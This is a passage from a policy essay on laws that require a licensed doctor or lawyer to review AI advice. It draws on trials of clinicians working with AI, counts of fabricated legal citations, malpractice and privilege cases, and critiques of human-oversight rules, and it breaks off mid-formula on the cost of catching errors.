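*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a widely cited trial from late 2023. Fifty doctors worked through complex written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors may have asked it poor questions or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation.

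Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, paid 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's estimate of the probability of disease and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The AI, an image classifier published in 2019, was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, measured by agreement with a panel of five senior specialists. Yet seeing its estimates did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. The estimates improved their accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

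Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes behind this result. Radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight, the opposite of automation bias. They also treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance of disease at 70 per cent, and the AI also says 70 per cent. If the two opinions were independent and half of all patients examined had the disease, the combined estimate should be about 84 per cent. But if both opinions rest on the same shadow, the AI has added little and the estimate should stay near 70.

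Radiologists who made only the first mistake would still do better with AI than without it, but the second can make them do worse. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its estimate. Case-by-case review instead gives every case to a person who also sees the AI's answer.

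These trials fit a broader pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, according to a summary by MIT Sloan. Combining them was more likely to help on tasks where people outperformed the AI. People outperformed AI on more tasks when researchers ran these experiments than they do now.

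Newer trials with stronger models show more benefit to doctors but the same gap between the assisted doctor and the AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two of them. In a 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients' care better than doctors without it, but they took longer and did not reliably beat GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial, Everett and colleagues compared giving the AI's opinion before and after the doctor's. Doctors did better with either order than with conventional resources, but neither order reliably beat the AI alone.

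Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) based the questions in *First, do NOHARM* on real ones that general doctors had sent to specialists. In 2026, they tested 101 American doctors with access to GPT-5.4. Doctors with AI wrote better plans than doctors without it but still scored below leading models. They often left out the AI's good recommendations. Adding all of the AI's recommendations to their plans would have raised their scores above that of the AI's advice alone, so the doctors were contributing something the AI lacked.

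In the same study, directly applying an AI system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37 per cent for doing nothing. On questions this hard, a good reviewer still has many errors to catch. However, more than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions, such as a necessary test that the AI never suggested. Like the missed kidney test in the renewal example, these are hard to spot in a finished plan.

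The best argument for keeping a doctor involved is that she may know things the AI doesn't. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, clinical history improved radiologists' accuracy, but the AI's estimates did not. Chanda and colleagues' exam-style questions gave dermatologists no such extra information, so the results probably understate what a doctor who has met the patient can add. But reviewers who see only the software's summary also lack that information. A doctor who approves a blood-pressure prescription without speaking to the patient is closer to those dermatologists than to the family doctor lawmakers seem to have had in mind.

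### Where people and AI work well together

Breast screening provides the strongest evidence that combining doctors and AI can improve care. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

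According to Sánchez, who reviews the trial's three reports, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. In the final results, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screenings with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be chance, but the trial showed that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse. This helps to rule out the possibility that the AI had found more harmless tumours while missing dangerous ones. Both systems correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

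The MASAI trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it. No group had the AI read mammograms alone, so the trial does not show how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists caught. It does show that a health service can safely reduce human checking if it uses the AI to decide which mammograms need the closest reading. A law requiring two radiologists to read every mammogram would have ruled out this better system.

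AI has also helped in colonoscopy, where software highlights possible growths during the examination. In a trial of 685 patients, doctors using the software found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 55 per cent of patients, compared with 40 per cent without it. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when a doctor can easily check its output. A glance is often enough to judge a highlighted spot, but checking a diagnosis requires much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this directly, but it is consistent with evidence cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

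Google has tested something closer to what licensing laws require. In a 2025 study, a version of its medical chatbot AMIE interviewed actors playing patients and drafted a diagnosis and a treatment plan. It could not give individual medical advice until a doctor had reviewed the draft and, if necessary, edited it. Google compared the chatbot with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and doctors following the same procedure. The chatbot's drafts were better, and so were the final decisions after a supervising doctor's review. Reviewing also took less time than a doctor's own consultation. However, Google was testing its own product, and the human clinicians were using an unfamiliar procedure that probably made them look worse than they are. The main comparison was between AI drafts and human drafts, so the study does not show how much the supervising doctor's review added.

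Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, had AI check its clinicians instead. Working with OpenAI, it installed software that read clinicians' notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal depending on whether it found a likely error. The clinician still made every decision. A 2025 study covered nearly 40,000 visits. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the software made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. The share of patients who later said they felt no better did not differ significantly between the two groups.

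The formula helps explain why this can work well. Busy clinicians make more errors than a good AI system does, so the software has more to find when it reviews their work, and it checks the thousandth note as closely as the first. The clinician has also seen the patient and can ignore a warning that makes no sense. But the clinician's hours remain the main cost of care, so this arrangement can improve the quality of a visit without doing much for people who can't get one.

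### Do reviewers lose the skill they need?

A doctor who always works with AI may become less able to notice what it misses. The main direct evidence comes from Budzyń and colleagues' study of four colonoscopy centres in Poland that introduced AI but continued to do some examinations without it. In examinations without AI, doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the change and 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The 19 doctors were all experienced, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

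This was not a randomised trial. Patients examined without AI after the change may have differed in ways that the records did not capture, and three months is too short to tell whether any loss of skill lasts. Care could still be better overall despite the loss, because the software may find more adenomas than the doctor has stopped noticing. The loss matters when the software is switched off or makes a mistake that the reviewer is supposed to catch. If the doctor in the earlier example caught 32 per cent of errors instead of 40 per cent, the break-even point would rise from 2.4 to 3 per cent.

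Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, extends the worry from individual doctors to whole professions. People learn to judge expert work by doing it themselves, often in junior jobs. A firm that replaces those jobs with AI saves money immediately, but the resulting shortage of experts later affects every firm in the profession. Lovett presents this as a prediction, distinct from the measured fall in unaided performance.

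He thinks the danger is greatest in fields without strong licensing, which may be one of the better arguments for a licence. Medical licensing requires new doctors to spend years treating patients under supervision, even if hospitals with AI would not otherwise pay for that training. American lawyers have less protection, because most states let graduates practise as soon as they pass the bar exam and a few other checks. They learn much of the job from the research and drafting that firms now give to AI.

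### Fabricated citations

The best-known AI error in law is the fabricated citation, in which a chatbot supports an argument with a court decision that does not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers $5,000 after they filed a brief containing cases invented by ChatGPT.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, maintains a database of court decisions that deal with AI hallucinations in legal filings. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin does not consider the total very high, and he mainly credits better AI models and tools for the fall. If he is right, the fall mostly reflects a lower AI error rate rather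 than better checking by lawyers.

Most of the people who file fabricated citations have no lawyer. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American cases in the database on 12 October. Of these, 885 (59 per cent) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39 per cent) involved lawyers. The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that more than 800 of the cases worldwide involve licensed lawyers.

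Penalties for lawyers have varied widely. Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 American lawyers' cases led to a professional sanction, and 158 included a financial penalty or an award of costs, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Several judges have indicated that they would have been more lenient if the lawyers had admitted the problem promptly. Lawyers don't always check more carefully after being caught. Masnick (2026) describes lawyers for an American anti-pornography group who replaced a brief containing fake cases with a corrected version that contained more of them.

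By March 2026, courts had also imposed financial sanctions on at least 24 Americans who represented themselves, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. Charlotin told the publication that many of them were vexatious litigants, people who repeatedly bring groundless cases.

Lawyers already had a duty to check what they file. The American Bar Association, the largest association of American lawyers, applied that duty to AI in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. It advises that how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task, but it sets no minimum. It also advises that law firm managers must set clear policies on using AI. Some courts go further and require a certificate about AI use. eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026) describes a rule considered by the federal appeals court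 for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi that would have required anyone who used AI to certify that a human had checked the text for accuracy. The court did not adopt the rule.

Using software made for lawyers is not a sufficient precaution. Most entries in the database do not identify the AI tool, but Vaquill found roughly 30 to 40 cases involving American lawyers that name a product sold to the profession. In one, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, which comes from the publisher of the legal database Westlaw.

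### Why the count gives no catch rate

The hundreds of lawyers' cases in Charlotin's database don't establish that lawyers are poor reviewers of AI, because the database can't be used to calculate what share of AI's mistakes they catch. A fabricated citation enters the database only if the lawyer misses it, an opponent or judge notices it, the court discusses it in a decision, and Charlotin learns of that decision. If a lawyer checks a citation and deletes it before filing, there is no public record of it. Charlotin notes that the database does not track all fake citations or all uses of AI in court.

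Suppose, for simplicity, that each of the 587 American cases involved one fake citation and that courts noticed every one that lawyers missed. If AI had given lawyers 58,700 fake citations, they would have caught 99 per cent of them. If it had given them 700, they would have caught 16 per cent. The database is compatible with both rates because it doesn't include the fake citations that lawyers caught. The 59 to 39 split also doesn't show that lawyers check more carefully than people who represent themselves, since we would need to know how many filings each group prepared with AI.

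The cases show that a licence, a professional duty and the threat of a fine are sometimes not enough to make a person do a very easy check. Looking up whether a cited case exists takes about a minute, far less than judging whether a treatment plan omits an important test. Courts also have a safeguard that most professional work lacks, because an opposing lawyer has a strong motive to find mistakes. When a lawyer uses AI to draft a will, no opponent checks it, and a mistake may come to light only after the client has died.

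Software can do the easiest checks better than a tired lawyer. Hicks, who writes for the non-profit Free Law Project, describes a free tool that checks every citation in a brief against more than 18 million in its records and flags any it cannot find. Other mistakes take more skill to catch. Noticing that a real case doesn't support the point it is cited for requires careful reading. Recent tests found that even the strongest models sometimes concede a point unnecessarily or drop a good argument the client made earlier. Hicks thinks only a lawyer who knows the client and the case will catch these errors.

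This division of labour suggests that a lawyer's review is most valuable where nobody is counting mistakes. Researchers could measure that value by giving lawyers AI-written briefs with known errors of each kind, much as Qazi and colleagues did with doctors. It would be especially useful to give some of the lawyers only 15 minutes per brief, since requiring lawyers to review cheap legal help will probably produce reviews of about that length.

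### Can the law require good review?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms at the University of Michigan, made an influential argument against human oversight rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms and argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight those policies require. The rules can then do harm by making it easier to adopt a flawed system. An agency can answer complaints about errors by pointing to the official who has the final say, and when something goes wrong, that official can take the blame instead of the people who bought or built the software.

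ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of an algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. If the report was accurate, licensed doctors approved every rejection, which made the process look more careful than it was.

A reviewer may also be unable to see that a system is failing. Hundreds of American hospitals used software from the company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez reports that when outside researchers tested it on more than 38,000 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false alarms. A doctor who sees one alert at a time cannot easily discover either figure, because that requires collecting the results for thousands of patients.

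Green argues that before an institution uses an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm suits the task and that people can actually provide the oversight it proposes. The public should be able to examine that evidence. In medicine, a company whose software writes prescriptions would have to measure how many errors the reviewing doctor caught, since merely hiring a doctor to approve the prescriptions would not satisfy the regulator.

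The usual reply is that Green's evidence counts only against bad review, and that regulators could require better review. *From model failure to system harm* cites recent arguments that a clinician's presence is not enough unless she has the knowledge, time and authority to intervene. That sounds right, but the evidence for particular improvements varies a lot.

Asking reviewers to form their own opinion first gives them something to compare with the AI's answer, but it does not reliably protect against the AI's mistakes. Chanda and colleagues' doctors all committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, and they still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that the AI disagreed with. Independent opinions may be more useful if nobody revises them. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* summarises a study that combined over 40,000 diagnoses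 by people and AI systems on more than 2,100 written cases. The combined diagnoses were more accurate than those of either people or AI alone, because the two tend to make different mistakes. But this requires a doctor to diagnose every case from scratch, which removes most of the saving from using AI.

Helping reviewers decide when to doubt the AI has had some success. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial from 2026, 72 doctors with AI training evaluated six cases with advice from ChatGPT. The advice again contained planted errors in three of the cases. Some doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and a green, yellow or red light for each piece of advice. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw the advice alone. The light was based on the average rating from three other AI models,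 so part of the improvement may come from AI catching AI's mistakes. Wu and colleagues also found that having one model revise another's advice could reduce potential harm, provided the final reviewer was a strong model. Combining models from different companies worked better than having a single company's models review their own work.

Giving reviewers more time would presumably help too, since nobody can check a medical record in 1.2 seconds. But none of these trials tested a minimum time per case, and a bored reviewer can keep a record open for five minutes without reading it. Longer reviews also cost more, and patients may end up paying for them.

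Planting errors is probably the most useful improvement, because it encourages doctors to pay attention and also measures their catch rate, the share of errors they notice. Airport security software already inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. A clinic could do the same with prescription renewals, as long as it removed every planted error before the order reached a pharmacy. If the AI is wrong in 1 per cent of renewals, the clinic would have to recheck about 10,000 reviewed cases to find 100 real errors and see whether its doctors had caught them. With 100 planted errors, it could estimate the catch rate to within about ten percentage points.

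To estimate false corrections, the clinic also needs to record what reviewers change. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, so that an auditor can count changes for the worse as well as for the better. The state laws described earlier require a professional to review or approve the AI's output but do not require any of these figures. The people who write planted errors may choose mistakes that are easier to spot than the ones the software makes. A regulator could reduce that problem by reusing errors that earlier reviewers missed.

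## Does a licence make someone answer for the harm?

The strongest defence of requiring a licensed intermediary is that even a doctor who catches few of an AI system's errors gives an injured patient someone to sue for malpractice. The doctor is usually insured, and a board can take away her licence. She also owes her patients loyalty and confidentiality, whereas software has no duties and those of the company that provides it are often unclear. But these protections differ a lot in value, and some depend on the professional doing much more than approving a finished answer.

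### Malpractice

To win a malpractice case, a patient must show that the doctor owed her a duty of care, fell below the profession's standard, and injured her as a result. A doctor who signs a prescription has probably taken on that duty even if she never speaks to the patient. Haupt points out in *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* that the doctor also can't defend bad advice as free speech.

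A company that offers AI advice without a doctor has more ways to resist a claim. American free-speech law broadly protects people who give wrong medical advice outside a professional relationship, according to Haupt's work, as described in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. The injured person can argue instead that the software is a defective product, but Pasquale (2024) notes in *The Price of Autonomy* that American courts have tended to treat software as a service and have been reluctant to apply product liability to it. That may be changing, since in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim against Character.AI go ahead.

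Two lawsuits filed in San Francisco in 2026 test what OpenAI owes people who take ChatGPT's health advice. In May, a college student's family alleged that ChatGPT had recommended a mixture of Xanax and kratom on the day he overdosed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). In July, Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, sued over several hundred messages about his dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure. Tech Justice Law Project's *Winters Complaint* (2026) describes the messages as personalised and inaccurate medical advice. Winters says the chatbot talked him out of seeking care weeks before a blood clot in his lung nearly killed him. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is not a doctor, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice*. If a doctor had written those messages to a patient, Winters would still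 have to prove that they were negligent and had harmed him, but few would dispute that the doctor owed him a duty of care.

Contracts also make it harder to hold an AI company liable than a licensed professional. OpenAI's 2025 terms of use limited its liability to $100 or a year's fees, whichever was greater. A lawyer generally may not ask a client to sign away a future malpractice claim unless the client has separate legal advice. Courts often reject such waivers from patients too, though Pasquale cites a New York decision that upheld one because an experimental treatment was the patient's only option. He thinks courts should be just as wary of waivers that protect AI companies.

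A malpractice claim may be harder to win, however, against a doctor who only reviews the AI's work. The profession's custom largely determines the standard of care. If most doctors approve AI renewals after a ten-second look, a patient harmed by one of those approvals may struggle to show that her doctor did anything wrong. Courts can decide that a whole industry's custom is too lax, as a federal appeals court did in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) when it held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although few tugs carried them. But courts have usually deferred more to custom in medicine than in other industries.

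Haupt also asks what happens to the standard of care once AI diagnoses better than doctors do. A doctor who overrules a correct recommendation might then be negligent. Her safest course would be to approve every recommendation, which would defeat the purpose of requiring her review.

### How few injured patients claim

Most people injured by medical negligence never make a claim. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio et al., 1991) compared about 30,000 New York hospital records from 1984 with the state's malpractice claims. Doctors who reviewed the records judged that negligence had injured 280 patients, only eight of whom had made a claim. Studdert and colleagues (2000) repeated the study in Utah and Colorado and found that 97 per cent of negligently injured patients had not sued. Eighteen patients in their sample did sue, and the reviewers found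 no negligence in 14 of those cases.

These figures are old and cover only hospital patients. The courts also handle claims more accurately than the Utah and Colorado sample might suggest. In a later study of 1,452 closed claims, Studdert and colleagues (2006) found that 73 per cent of claims that involved a medical error led to a payment, while 72 per cent of those without one led to no payment. The main weakness is that so few injured patients make a claim.

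Many people harmed by a professional's mistake don't know that anyone made one. Others can't find a lawyer, because lawyers who work for a share of the award turn down small cases. Both problems are probably worse for errors that a professional would miss when reviewing routine AI output. A woman who spends two years on a second-rate blood-pressure drug may never find out, and if she does, compensation for her losses may not cover the cost of an expert witness. A tenant whose lawyer approves a bad AI-drafted answer to an eviction suit usually has to prove, to win a malpractice claim, that she would have won the eviction case with a good one.

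Liability might still be useful if the fear of a lawsuit made doctors more careful. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) tested this by comparing American soldiers on active duty, who could not sue over their treatment in military hospitals, with their families, who could. Doctors treated the patients who could not sue about 5 per cent less intensively, with no measurable harm to them. This suggests that the threat of a lawsuit makes doctors do more without making patients better off. However, the study covered doctors treating patients, and a doctor who is bored from checking many AI recommendations may have more room to become careful.

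### Loyalty

Doctors and lawyers owe a fiduciary duty to put the client's interests first, which gives a client who can't judge the advice some assurance about the adviser's motives. For instance, a lawyer may not represent both the tenant and the landlord in an eviction, or let whoever pays the bill direct her judgment.

An AI company must keep its contracts and not deceive its customers, but it has no general duty to put their interests first. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed treating companies that hold people's data as "information fiduciaries", with some duties of this kind. Haupt favours a simpler approach for professional AI, which is to apply the same duties that human professionals already have.

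A reviewer employed by the AI company owes loyalty to the patient, but her employer may earn more when she approves more. Doctors employed by hospitals face a similar conflict. But a family doctor sees the same patients for years and will lose some of them if they stop trusting her. A remote reviewer may not face that pressure, because her patients may never learn her name.

Some of a lawyer's duties protect other people. Nippon Life alleges in its suit against OpenAI that ChatGPT drafted baseless court filings, which a lawyer would have had to refuse to draft. Involving a lawyer in such cases benefits the courts and the other side, but the client pays for it.

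### Confidentiality and privilege

A lawyer must keep a client's information confidential, and attorney-client privilege generally prevents a court from forcing either of them to reveal what they said to each other when seeking or giving legal advice. The work-product doctrine also protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Medical privilege is less consistent. American federal courts recognise a privilege for conversations with psychotherapists but no general one for conversations with doctors, although many states recognise one.

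Someone who describes her legal trouble or symptoms to a consumer chatbot relies mainly on the company's privacy policy to keep that information private. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action by two ChatGPT users, who allege that people at outside companies read users' conversations without consent. Bradbury's *Your AI chats could be used in court* (2026) reports that The Washington Post has found 12 legal cases in which someone used chat histories.

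The leading ruling on privilege came in February 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*. The defendant, the target of a securities-fraud investigation, used Anthropic's Claude to analyse his legal position after receiving a grand jury subpoena. His lawyers had not told him to do this. FBI agents searching his home found about 31 documents recording the exchanges. Judge Jed Rakoff held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected them (HSF Kramer, *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged*, 2026). Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose what users typed.

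Rakoff suggested that the chats might have been privileged if a lawyer had directed the work. Claude might then have functioned like "a highly trained professional" acting as the lawyer's agent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel*. But giving a lawyer the chats afterwards does not make them privileged. Under a licensed intermediary requirement, a client who works with a chatbot for a week and then sends the result to a lawyer for approval may therefore have no privilege over that week's chats. To have any chance of privilege, she would need to involve the lawyer from the start, which costs more.

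Courts have not agreed on how far this goes. A week before *Heppner*, a federal court in Michigan refused to make a woman who was representing herself in a civil case hand over her ChatGPT material (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). That case, *Warner*, was decided on work-product protection, which in federal civil cases covers material that a party prepares herself. Gil (2026) reports in the Israeli newspaper Globes that a Texas court also protected a ChatGPT consultation in a commercial dispute. *Warner* may matter more than *Heppner* for people who can't afford a lawyer, because they are the most likely to prepare a civil case alone.

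Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call Rakoff's ruling flawed and a threat to the legal help AI can provide. They argue that under his reasoning, a defendant would lose his privilege merely by using an AI translator to talk to his lawyer. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the ruling on the ground that people converse with a chatbot, so telling it a secret is more like telling a third party. This defence fits existing law reasonably well, but it does not explain why the law should treat a tenant's questions to a chatbot so differently from the same questions to a lawyer. A legislature could protect both without requiring a lawyer to review anything, but for now privilege is one of the clearest advantages of hiring a lawyer.

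### Discipline

Filing a complaint with a licensing board is free, and the board can act without proof that anyone was injured. Discipline could therefore reach many of the careless reviewers whom no patient sues, though boards' records suggest that it often doesn't.

Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, spent hundreds of hours at licensing board meetings, often as the only outsider. In *The Licensing Racket* (2025), she argues that boards, which members of the profession usually dominate, protect insiders and lack the resources to investigate the people they do want to discipline. One of her examples is Tennessee's board for alarm-system contractors. Most of the complaints it received came from consumers about problems such as poor installation, according to Marginal Revolution's review, also titled *The Licensing Racket* (2025). Yet the board was ten times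 more likely to act on an allegation of unlicensed work than on a complaint about quality or safety, according to an extract posted by Free Market Alternative (2025).

Unlicensed work may be easier to prove than bad work, which could explain part of that gap, and alarm installers are very different from doctors. But Allensworth also describes medical and nursing boards that ignored or forgave serious misconduct, including professionals who demanded sex in return for prescriptions. Public Citizen, a consumer group, reported a similar pattern in 2011. It identified 10,672 doctors whose hospitals had revoked or restricted their right to practise there. State boards had taken no action against 55 per cent of them. Their own colleagues had already found reason to restrict these doctors, so the number of trivial complaints can't fully explain the boards' inaction.

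Allensworth says in Legal Talk Network's *The Licensing Racket takes aim at professional licensing in America* (2025) that lawyers govern themselves even more than other professions do. By Markovic's figures, given earlier, Wisconsin charged about one lawyer with misconduct for every 46 complaints, while the average across the states he compared was roughly one for every 23. Many complaints concern rudeness or a lost case, so a low rate doesn't prove that regulators neglect complaints. But a client who complains that her lawyer barely read an AI-drafted contract is unlikely to see the lawyer disciplined.

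An AI company has no professional licence to lose, although a state can sue it or withdraw a waiver like Utah's. Haupt accepts that professional discipline suits AI poorly, because software is not deterred by sanctions as a person is. She would hold the human user responsible for using it competently. But the software's developers can be deterred, and they can correct a mistake in every copy, whereas suspending one doctor leaves the software unchanged.

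### Insurance

Insurance determines whether a patient who wins her case gets paid. A malpractice insurer can cover a judgment that would bankrupt the doctor, and it has a financial reason to ask how the doctor works. But a licence does not guarantee that a professional is insured. Most American states let lawyers practise without malpractice insurance, though Oregon and Idaho require it.

It is also unclear how insurers will treat a doctor who approves hundreds of AI recommendations a day. A representative of The Doctors Company, a large malpractice insurer, said in MDLinx's *AI and malpractice risk* that the legal system was ill-equipped to handle the risk AI presents. A small AI company may have little money to pay damages without insurance, though a large one may be able to. But a company can buy insurance without a licence, as Doctronic did when it insured its software against malpractice.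 A state that mainly wants patients to be paid could require every AI company to carry such insurance.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people who operate automated systems can end up taking the blame for failures they barely controlled, protecting the technology as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. She is mainly concerned with how the press and the public assign blame, though she thinks this influences legal liability.

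At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water. Early headlines blamed human error. Elish gives more weight to the control room's design and to managers who had ignored clogged filters for weeks.

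Her account of the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 is closer to professional review. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilots a specified amount of time to take over. If they then fail to cope, the pilots are the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned. A law that requires a doctor's approval can have the same effect. As long as the doctor had a chance to object, the company can say that its software worked and that missing the error was the doctor's fault.

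In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that its software had failed to recognise her correctly and that Uber had disabled the car's automatic braking. The safety driver, who had been looking down, later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors did not charge Uber.

A doctor paid for each signature fits Elish's description in some ways. She didn't build the software, she may see only the facts it retrieved, and her name is on the prescription. But she has more choice than a pilot in a falling aircraft, because she can slow down, ask for the full chart or turn down the job. If she signs without looking, she deserves some of the blame.

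Signing without looking can pay well even when the signer is liable for the harm. Suppose a doctor approves 100,000 renewals a year at $2 each and negligently misses ten errors that each cause $200,000 of harm. She earns $200,000 and, working 2,000 hours, has 72 seconds for each renewal. If all ten patients claimed and won, she or her insurer would owe $2 million, or $20 a signature, and nobody would do the job for $2. If only 3 per cent of injured patients claim, as in Utah and Colorado, the expected bill is $60,000, or 60 cents a signature. Only the 3 per cent is a real figure, but the example shows how a legal duty that looks frightening can cost little.

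Elish does not think every automated system creates a crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25 radiation machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer took the blame. The operators could not see the fault, and the accidents became widely known only after months of investigation. Harm from a bad prescription can also take months to appear, so investigators might trace it back to the software. They could do that only if the software's maker kept good records and shared them.

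### Keeping the professional responsible

Haupt and Pasquale both want professionals to remain responsible, for somewhat different reasons. Haupt's is that clients still need someone to trust when a professional uses AI. She would therefore keep the existing duties and update them, for example by requiring lawyers to understand the tools they rely on. She does not think AI always needs a human supervisor, but she says a system that advises people without one should need a licence before it is used.

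Pasquale's *The New Laws of Robotics* (2020) proposes that AI should complement professionals rather than replace them. He argues that medical evidence is hard for patients to interpret, and that companies have often skewed it in favour of their products. Many choices also involve values, such as whether to risk experimental knee surgery for the chance to run again. He told *Commonweal* that professions prevent owners and politicians from having all the power over a field.

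Pasquale's liability rules follow from this view. Suppose prescribing software warns a doctor that two drugs may interact, and she can override the warning. The software complements her work, so Pasquale would have a patient harmed by a faulty warning prove that the software's maker was negligent. If the software instead blocks the prescription and she can't override it, it has replaced her judgment. He would then hold the maker strictly liable, so it would pay for preventable harm even if it had taken reasonable care. The maker could still argue for lower damages by showing how well its system performs compared with doctors.

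The legal scholar Ryan Abbott objects that a machine safer than a typical person should be liable only for negligence, because strict liability discourages companies from offering it. Pasquale replies that a system can be safer on average and still fail a group of patients missing from its data. Those patients might lose a negligence case because the company met the usual standard overall. Strict liability gives the company a reason to find better data. If the cost threatens useful products, he would allow limits on damages or public support for insurance.

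However, under Pasquale's rules, a company can move from strict liability to negligence by adding a doctor who can override its software. The doctor with 72 seconds per renewal might be enough. Pasquale acknowledges that manufacturers may want a human in the loop partly to deflect liability, and that legal doctrines such as "competent human intervention" have tended to shift it onto the user. To prevent this, courts would have to ask what the doctor could realistically have noticed in the time she had, as well as whether she could override the software.

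The alternative is to hold the company that built or deployed the system responsible whether or not a professional signs. *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"*, published by CLEAR, an association of professional regulators, summarises one such proposal, under which companies would have to test accuracy, disclose limitations, keep records, identify conflicts of interest and pay for foreseeable harm. The proposal also includes human oversight, but it makes the organisation responsible. Pasquale's own book allows for this, since he asks only that some person or entity always be responsible for an AI system.

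A company can usually prevent the harm better than a reviewer can, because it can compare results across patients and fix the software. But Allensworth points out in Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* that it is hard to find out what went wrong inside the company. Strict liability reduces that problem because the patient doesn't have to prove carelessness, though she still has to discover that the software harmed her and find a lawyer willing to take the case.

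A legislature could make both the company and the reviewer liable. That would preserve the accountability supporters of the requirement want, without letting the company escape liability by cheaply buying a reviewer's signature. It would also raise the price of help. Pasquale acknowledges that strict liability may be too harsh in countries short of doctors, where the alternative to the machine may be no care. The same can be true in a rich country for a patient who can't get an appointment or a tenant who can't afford a lawyer.

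## What does the requirement cost people who need help?

Somebody has to pay the licensed reviewer, so the cost of her time sets a minimum price, however cheap the software becomes. A doctor who costs $150 an hour and spends five minutes on each case adds $12.50 to the price of each. Doctronic's $4 fee for a prescription renewal in Utah would pay for 96 seconds of her time, even if the company kept none of it.

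A 20-minute appointment with the same doctor would cost $50, so AI with a $12.50 review is still much cheaper than a doctor working alone. But if the software costs $4, adding the review roughly quadruples the price.

### What a caught error costs

The cost of catching one error is

*r*/(*ec*),

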